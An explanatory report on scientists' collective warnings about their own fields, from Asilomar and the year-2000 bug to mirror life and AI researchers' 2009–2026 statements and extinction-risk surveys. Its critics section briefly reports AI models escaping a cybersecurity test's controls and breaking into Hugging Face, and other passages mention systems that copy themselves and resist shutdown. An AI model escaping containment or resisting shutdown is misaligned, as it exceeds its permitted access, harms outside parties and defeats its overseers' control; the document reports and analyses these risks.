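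The critics also argue that the warning helped scientists keep control of their own regulation. The historian Susan Wright traces the rise and fall of the American and British controls in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), and has argued that commercial and international competition did much to end them. Singer wrote in 1976, in a letter that Grace quotes, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation." Berg fought the bills in Congress and told a California legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to a state bill. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, concedes that self-regulation may have secured scientists' autonomy in the short run, but argues that it has since created distrust.

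The desire to avoid regulation explains what scientists did after 1974 much better than it explains why they spoke up. If Berg and his colleagues had mainly wanted to avoid regulation, they could have said nothing. Their warning led to hearings, local restrictions and 16 bills, and by 1977 Berg was calling the exercise "nightmarish and disastrous". The first warnings were probably sincere. Self-interest had more influence on which dangers the conference discussed and who enforced the rules.

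Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Berg and Singer say they left out ethics deliberately, because they had little time and the applications were speculative and far off. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a Genetic Literacy Project excerpt from another article, reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because its organisers limited it to safety. This is plausible, since the scientists nearly failed to agree even on safety. It was a good reason to postpone a debate about altering human genes, which was then a distant prospect, but a weaker excuse for ignoring commerce, since the drug company Eli Lilly sent a representative to Asilomar and insulin made in bacteria was in clinical trials by 1980.

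A narrow agenda also does more harm if people later treat the meeting as a general model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha call the celebrated version of the event "Asilomar-in-memory" and argue that the public should help decide which kinds of progress are acceptable. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, had already told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was "a social decision".

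The biologists therefore exaggerated the chance that an ordinary experiment would start an epidemic, a hazard they could study and control in their own laboratories. They understated the dangers from weapons and commerce by saying much less about them. Addressing those dangers would have required sharing control with governments and the public. This pattern fits the prediction drawn from Gieryn's work, but imperfectly, because the moratorium was a real sacrifice and the guidelines slowed the scientists' own research.

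According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos has described three rival accounts of the Asilomar conference, which present it as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or a self-serving attempt to escape oversight. Each is partly right, because the scientists took responsibility for laboratory accidents, disrupted more research than they needed to, and kept most of the power to decide.

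### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the early decades of computing often stored only the last two digits of a year because memory was expensive. In 2000, their programs would read "00" as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1950 might subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. The American programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but few people listened. The consultant Peter de Jager had more success with "Doomsday 2000", published in *Computerworld* in 1993. By the late 1990s, people were predicting problems ranging from wrong electricity bills to failing power grids and accidental missile launches.

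Governments and companies spent heavily to check and repair their systems. The research firm Gartner put the likely worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department estimated that Americans alone would spend about $100 billion. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. One of the worse failures was at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where an error that nobody noticed until May made a computer miscalculate pregnant women's ages and give 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

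A US Senate committee concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis. The programmers had strong evidence that the fault was real, because they could set the clock forward on a copy of a system and watch what it did. Many programs failed, and engineers fixed them.

Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and that many small businesses also did less, but none of them suffered much. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending had been wasted, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

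The comparison is informative but not entirely fair. Russia relied less on computers and more on people who could take over by hand. Countries that prepared late could concentrate on their most important systems and learn from those that had started earlier. They also used software that American companies had already corrected. Italy had few problems at New Year, which suggests that the last and least urgent repairs elsewhere achieved little, but not that banks could safely have left their main computers unrepaired.

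The programmers were right about the fault, but the predictions of widespread collapse had much less support. No one could test whether thousands of small failures on the same day would combine to bring down the electricity supply, and there is little evidence from places that prepared less that they would have. Many of the people making such predictions sold repairs or advice. Managers also had a reason to overspend, because they would be blamed for a failure but not for an unnecessary precaution.

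### Judging a warning that people heeded

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been mistaken or the precautions may have worked. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, there is a 90% chance of disaster, but precautions would reduce that to 5%. If no disaster happens, the observer should put the chance that the danger was real at about 9% if nobody took precautions, and about 49% if people did.

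| What people did | Chance of no disaster if the danger was real | Chance of no disaster if it was not | Observer's belief that the danger was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the warning | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| Heeded the warning | 95% | 100% | 49% |

If people ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, that is strong evidence that the warning was wrong. But if they take precautions, almost nothing can be learned from the absence of a catastrophe, and the better the precautions, the less can be learned. Those who gave the warning can always say that the precautions prevented a catastrophe, and their critics can always say that the danger was never real.

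Other evidence can help show whether precautions prevented accidents or were unnecessary. Researchers can compare places that took different precautions, as in the comparison of Italy with Britain, or test the mechanism safely, for example by setting a computer's clock forward. They can also relax the precautions gradually and watch for accidents. The NIH did this with recombinant DNA, which is why the verdict on Asilomar is much firmer than the one on the year 2000 problem. The strict rules might explain the lack of accidents between 1975 and 1978, but not the lack of accidents after the NIH relaxed them.

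Even so, a safe record is weaker evidence than it seems when one accident could be enormous. By the rule that critics applied to Fouchier's figures, a million experiments without harm show only that the average risk is probably below about three in a million per experiment. If one accident could kill a million people, a risk near that limit would still mean about three expected deaths per experiment. Biologists' confidence therefore depends heavily on what they have learned about how the bacteria behave. The record also provides little evidence about rare experiments designed to make a germ more dangerous, such as the flu work of 2011.

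### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would have all of these reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They included Thomas Inglesby, the critic of the flu experiments, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. The scientists argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary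 bacteria might not affect them either. If mirror bacteria escaped and could feed themselves, nobody could retrieve them, and they might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. It asked scientists not to create them, and funders not to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. It did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs. A technical report of about 300 pages explained the reasoning and its uncertainties.

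Scientists discussed the warning at several meetings the following year, beginning with a 50th anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that the summit brought together 300 people from 25 countries and many disciplines and walks of life, a much broader group than in 1975. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life among the subjects of the summit's appeals. At further meetings in Paris and Manchester, participants considered which research to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

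Sceptics have mostly questioned how urgent the danger is and how far restrictions should reach. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, has argued that a mirror organism is a remote prospect and that fear of it should not stop useful chemistry. The threat itself is also scientifically uncertain, because mirror bacteria would be badly adapted to a world where most food has the wrong handedness, and immune systems might still partly respond to them.

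The authors' willingness to restrict their own field makes the 2024 warning more credible, but most of them gave up little. In 1974 biologists postponed experiments they were ready to do. The 2024 authors renounced something that few laboratories were pursuing and none could yet make, and the work with commercial promise could continue. Some of them, including Inglesby, also specialise in preventing biological catastrophes, so they have a professional interest in the subject.

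Fears about recombinant DNA faded partly because similar genetic exchanges had long occurred in nature, and physicists likewise argued that cosmic rays had long produced collisions like those in colliders. Biologists know of no mirror bacteria in nature, so they can't make this kind of argument about mirror life. If everyone heeds the warning, there will also be no accident record to study, and relaxing the precautions gradually would be reckless if a single escape could be irreversible. Scientists can still test parts of the warning safely, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce. A strong response would suggest less danger, while a weak one would support the warning but not show whether a whole organism could survive outside a laboratory.

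## What have AI researchers said together about the dangers of AI?

AI researchers have also warned about their own work, but for decades their joint statements were mostly reassuring. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers wanted the public to know how unlikely a disaster was. In contrast, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 about a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to control it.

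Individual researchers had worried much earlier. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave no date and proposed no precautions.

### Two reassuring panels

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the question in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, appointed about two dozen prominent researchers to a panel on the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen to recall the biologists' meeting there. According to their interim report, the panel members were generally sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve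 themselves faster and faster. The panel wanted researchers to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It also recommended more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

The AI panel was judging machines that nobody knew how to build, unlike the biologists of 1975, who had judged experiments they were ready to do. Scepticism was reasonable for the near future, but the panel's short report gave hardly any of the reasoning behind its conclusion, so outsiders could not check that reasoning as Kent checked the collider physicists'. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so it is hard to know exactly what the others had judged unlikely.

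Horvitz later helped found and fund Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to publish a report every few years. A panel of 17 people wrote the first, in 2016, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They considered how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030, and left out military uses. They did not examine what might happen after 2030, so "imminent" is an important limit on their finding.

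### The 2016 dispute over what experts believed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the danger famous with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had served on the 2009 panel, thought Bostrom was frightening people without support from the field. He had a poll sent to the 193 distinguished members whom the AAAI had named fellows, asking when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

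Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His September 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* was titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed it was close, so the fellows' answers were compatible with his book. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 15 years might have thought it harmless. Another who expected it in 40 years, and thought it had a 10% chance of killing everyone, would have answered "more than 25 years", and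 Etzioni would have counted that fellow as unworried.

The dispute was partly boundary-work, an argument over who counts as an expert. Etzioni objected that an earlier survey by Bostrom and a colleague had drawn many of its replies from people at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on human-level AI, and only 29 from the most cited researchers. He polled AAAI fellows instead, which counted the senior members of his own society as experts and left Bostrom out. This exclusion fits the prediction that a field will try to exclude someone whose warnings threaten its reputation. Dafoe and Russell called their reply "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", using "we" to present the worry as one held within the field.

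Etzioni was right that 29 replies are a weak basis for claims about a whole field. He may also have been right that most fellows were not worried, but his poll could not show that.

### From research priorities to extinction

Worried researchers had begun to organise before this dispute. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, a goal almost nobody could oppose. In 2017 the institute held its own meeting at Asilomar, where participants adopted 23 principles. One was that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict controls. Another was that people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, but it included no estimate of that impact.

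The tone changed in March 2023, when the institute published a new letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The letter asked whether "we" should risk loss of control, but did not estimate the risk or explain why six months would be enough. Struckman and Kupiec found that many signatories had not expected a pause, and no leading laboratory announced one.

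In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, described it as a "coming out" for people who had expressed such concerns only in private. The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it, and it did not call for any specific action.

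Some researchers objected to the whole subject. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and distracted regulators from exploited workers and stolen data. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner like Hinton and Bengio, wrote that AI researchers' most common reaction to such prophecies was "face palming". Neither LeCun nor Hendrycks offered much evidence of what most researchers thought.

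### Professional societies and lists of signatures

Two weeks after the March 2023 letter, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI responded with a calmer one. They acknowledged AI's errors and bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs. They called for more research and wider cooperation, but did not mention extinction or ask for a pause.

In March 2025 another AAAI panel, led by the society's president, Francesca Rossi, reported on the future of AI research. Ethics and safety was one of its 17 topics. The panel thought that the risks had become more urgent and that the technical and regulatory means to deal with them were lacking. Most people who answered its survey nevertheless opposed halting research on human-level AI until researchers could fully control it. The society had been comfortable about the risks in 2009 and was concerned by 2025, but it was less alarmed than the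 people who signed the open letters.

Researchers' opinion appears to have changed partly because different organisations collected it. The AAAI and a university organised the reassuring panels, while campaigning organisations wrote most of the alarming letters. A society chooses its panel from many specialities, whether or not the members are worried, while researchers decide for themselves whether to sign an open letter. But a panel has to agree on its wording, which can make its report calmer than its members are. The same person can appear in both kinds of document. Thomas Dietterich sat on the sceptical 2009 panel, then became president of the AAAI, and in November 2026 signed a statement accusing Anthropic of recklessness.

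In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much larger request, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 130,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and many celebrities and politicians. The statement did not define consensus or name anyone to decide when it existed. A broad coalition repeated both conditions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which also demanded that people be able to shut powerful systems down promptly.

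Few people at the AI companies signed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, none of them leaders.

### Pacing the Frontier

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked for whistleblower protections and listed human extinction among the risks of AI. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had about 90 times as many signatories and far more powerful ones, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and chief executive, Dario Amodei.

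The argument has four steps:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that AI's capabilities would rapidly outgrow people's ability to understand or control them.
3. Society may therefore need the option of buying time to deal with the risks.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down do not exist.

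The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their employers made no commitments. The statement does not specify what the tools would be, what would trigger their use or how countries would verify that others were complying. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

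The signatories' personal comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google reasoned that if AI would be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about introducing it. Both could sign the statement because it commits them only to wanting the option of a slowdown.

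*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list from 28 July, lists 1,134 names and the signatories' most common employers. The table compares these figures with those for the October statement. The October figure for Google covers only Google DeepMind.

| Company | Staff who signed the call for a ban in October 2025 | Staff who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July 2026 |
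|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

The number of signatories from the first three companies rose from 15 to 1,054 in nine months. AI had become much more capable in that time, and some people had probably changed their minds. But the second text was also easier for employees to sign. The first called on governments to ban what several of their employers were trying to build, while the second called for research into an option. Senior executives had also signed the second, which made it safer for their staff to sign, though 267 people still did so anonymously. We can't tell from the numbers how much of the increase came from greater fear and how much from an easier request. The signatories also don't represent the industry evenly, because 47% of the names came from Anthropic.

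Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter that July urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to decline. Someone can consistently support both letters, but a government that wanted to control the pace of all frontier AI development would also have to deal with open-weight models, which are harder to control once released.

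### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 13 September the post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the episode.

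*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, though not fake, and thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), he said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory, while OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He suggested that a solution might need costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

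In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over, and that executives who chose sensible phrases for the press expressed fear in private. Paul Berg's committee, by contrast, had privately been less worried about recombinant DNA than its public letter implied.

Several colleagues confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something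 that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his own probability of "literal extinction", but he thought humanity would need luck at the current pace.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and then "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

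These replies are good evidence that serious fear exists inside the companies, because the people writing them worked there and used their own names, but they don't show how common it is. Zeteo collected replies from nine people, and colleagues who disagreed had little reason to join such a public argument. Coxon had been at Anthropic only since the summer and had not worked on alignment, so he was better placed to report what his colleagues said than to judge how likely extinction was.

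The heads of the companies soon joined in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo points out that they agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

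### Critics of the September warnings

Security specialists interpreted the incidents that alarmed Coxon differently. That July, OpenAI models had escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future, so he disagreed about what to do first, but not necessarily about whether AI could one day kill everyone. In August, Trail of Bits, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter from OpenAI calling for joint work on cyberdefence.

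The computer scientist Newport wrote in *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay* that Anthropic's employees were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't prevent themselves from deploying, and had no interest in stopping. He called this rhetoric "deranged". His complaint about their conduct would be strongest if they were right about the danger, but he did not believe they were.

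A more useful objection came from Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Benthall used a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the chance of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event could harm, and vulnerability is how severe the harm would be. The warnings described the exposure, which is every human life, but named the hazard only as "AI". By contrast, the physicists at Brookhaven considered a specific hazard, a negatively charged strangelet, and could list what had to be true for one to destroy the Earth. Axios notes that "doom" covers people using AI to make biological weapons as well as systems that copy themselves and resist being shut down. Two researchers who both put the chance of doom at 10% may therefore be talking about different events.

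Benthall is right about the posts, but a post on X is a poor place to look for a technical argument. Researchers have described possible routes to loss of control in detail elsewhere, and those arguments deserve to be judged on their own merits. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that similar warnings had little effect for years, and thinks the posts spread because the summer's incidents and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made the public uneasy.

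### Reactions in China

The Chinese government rejected the September calls. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and Beijing compared the calls to a Cold War playbook. Amodei had given Beijing a reason for suspicion by writing in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. President Trump, whom TechRadar quotes as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", also refused to slow down because he thought China would catch up.

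Some Chinese researchers and business leaders have taken positions much closer to those of the Western signatories than their government did that week. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not, and the Future of Life Institute found no signatories at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. *Pacing the Frontier* addressed its request to the US government, so it is little guide to what Chinese developers would accept.

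### The statement against Anthropic

The last large statement of 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accused Anthropic of recklessness. It appeared on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The Future of Life Institute publicised it, and two of its leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed.

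Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a signed statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. The signatories wrote that the company warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that served its own interests and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. They did not say what Anthropic would have to do to become safe, or whether its rivals were safer.

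Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Some, such as Dietterich and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, are eminent AI researchers. Many others are mathematicians, philosophers, lawyers or novelists, and one is a former prime minister of Nepal. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, also signed. People could sign because they think Anthropic might kill everyone, or because they think it exaggerates that danger to gain influence. The statement is therefore much better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of what AI researchers think about extinction.

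The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence that is not in the published statement. The release opens by saying "experts agree" that the pursuit of self-improving AI will rapidly create systems we cannot control, but it cites no survey of experts. Etzioni did cite a poll when he made the opposite claim about experts ten years earlier, although the poll used the wrong question.

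### What someone can believe and still sign

None of these panels or statements gives a probability of catastrophe. Most also give no date and little explanation of how it would happen.

| Text | Danger | Date | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Loss of control, which the panel doubted | None | Research, and reassurance for the public |
| One Hundred Year Study, 2016 | No imminent threat to humanity | Up to 2030 | More government expertise and research funding |
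| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control, as a question | None | A pause of at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | None | "A global priority" |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Several, from lost jobs to extinction | None for the harm | A ban until two conditions are met |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI advancing beyond human control | Automated research "could be close" | Tools for slowing development |
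| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Concentrated power and AI escaping control | None | Rejection of Anthropic's bid for power |

Researchers could sign the extinction statement of May 2023 while disagreeing about how likely extinction is and what might cause it. One signatory might put the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 in 10,000, which is 800,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Another might put it at 50%, or 4 billion expected deaths. Both could reasonably call the risk a global priority, although their estimates differ by a factor of 5,000. Signatories might also fear different events. Someone worried about a terrorist using AI to design a plague would want to restrict access to the most capable models, but that would do little to reassure someone who expects the models to escape control.

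The organisers have good reason to leave out the numbers, since fewer people would sign with every added detail, and a government can begin preparing for a danger without a precise probability. But readers can't infer from 1,171 signatures that all the signatories think a catastrophe is likely. Hubinger's reply to Coxon specified an event, a probability and a ten-year period, so readers could learn more from it about one researcher's view of extinction than from any of the joint statements.

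## What do surveys and forecasts by AI researchers show?

Several groups have asked AI researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a signature doesn't show this. In the best-known survey, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Typical answers from other groups have ranged from below 1% to about 50%. Much of this spread comes from who was asked and how the question was worded, and none of the respondents has a record of predicting such events correctly.

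### The survey behind the 5% figure

Katja Grace has led surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In autumn 2023, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research and offered to pay them for taking part. 2,778 people replied, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. In 2025, AI Impacts still listed the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the well-known figures from the 2023 survey are three years old and predate the warnings of 2026.

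Almost all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, the median answer was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions, and each respondent received one at random.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median probability |
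|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

These medians cannot all be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

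Wording affected the answers about timing even more. As a group, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. The mean answer to the first version in the table was 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Someone who considers all the respondents equally credible should use the mean, since it is the probability they would get on average by believing a respondent picked at random. Even among the roughly 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

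### Who answered and who refused

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who sat on the sceptical 2009 panel, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at everything, and he thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

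Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes but not to the three versions in the table, because someone who thinks such machines are impossible could have answered 0% to those. He was surely right in his broader complaint that few respondents were doing "a careful risk analysis". Grace does not claim that they were. She argues that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody in AI was worried.

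His refusal also raises the problem of non-response. If researchers who think the danger is silly ignore the invitation, the respondents will seem more worried than the field as a whole is. Grace describes several checks for this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the word "extinction". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed safety campaigners can't have produced that figure.

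These checks are good, but they mostly concern people who opened the survey, and 85% of those invited never answered a question. Grace estimated from a tiny informal poll that about 10% of these non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. If they all thought the risk was below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median for all 20,000 would still be about 5%, because at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. If 20% of non-respondents stayed away for this reason, the median would fall below 5%. The result is fairly robust, but it depends on how many people stayed away because of their opinions, which nobody has measured well.

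It is also unclear whether people who answer 5% mean it. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, researchers first told people the odds of some rare events (lightning kills about one person in 300,000), then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one such result. Her reply is reasonable, but the experiment still suggests that some people have no settled probability in mind and that the form of the question influences their answer.

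### Greatest worries and probabilities

A University College London team asked AI researchers about their worries instead of asking for a forecast. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and only 3% named an existential risk when asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" When the first results came out, Tech Brew (2025) quoted the team's view that a few powerful people were drowning out the wide range of opinion in the field.

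Ananya Karanam read and sorted the 3,718 answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, alignment and control for 4%, advanced AI for 2% and human disempowerment for 1%, so up to about a tenth were about AI becoming too powerful or escaping control. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes that the survey suggests they are not.

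That conclusion doesn't follow, because the UCL team asked people for their greatest worry, while Grace asked for the probability of extinction. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will spread misinformation during elections. This researcher would give Grace an answer of 5% but might well name misinformation to the UCL team. If every researcher answered this way, Grace would find a median of 5% and the UCL team would find nobody who named extinction.

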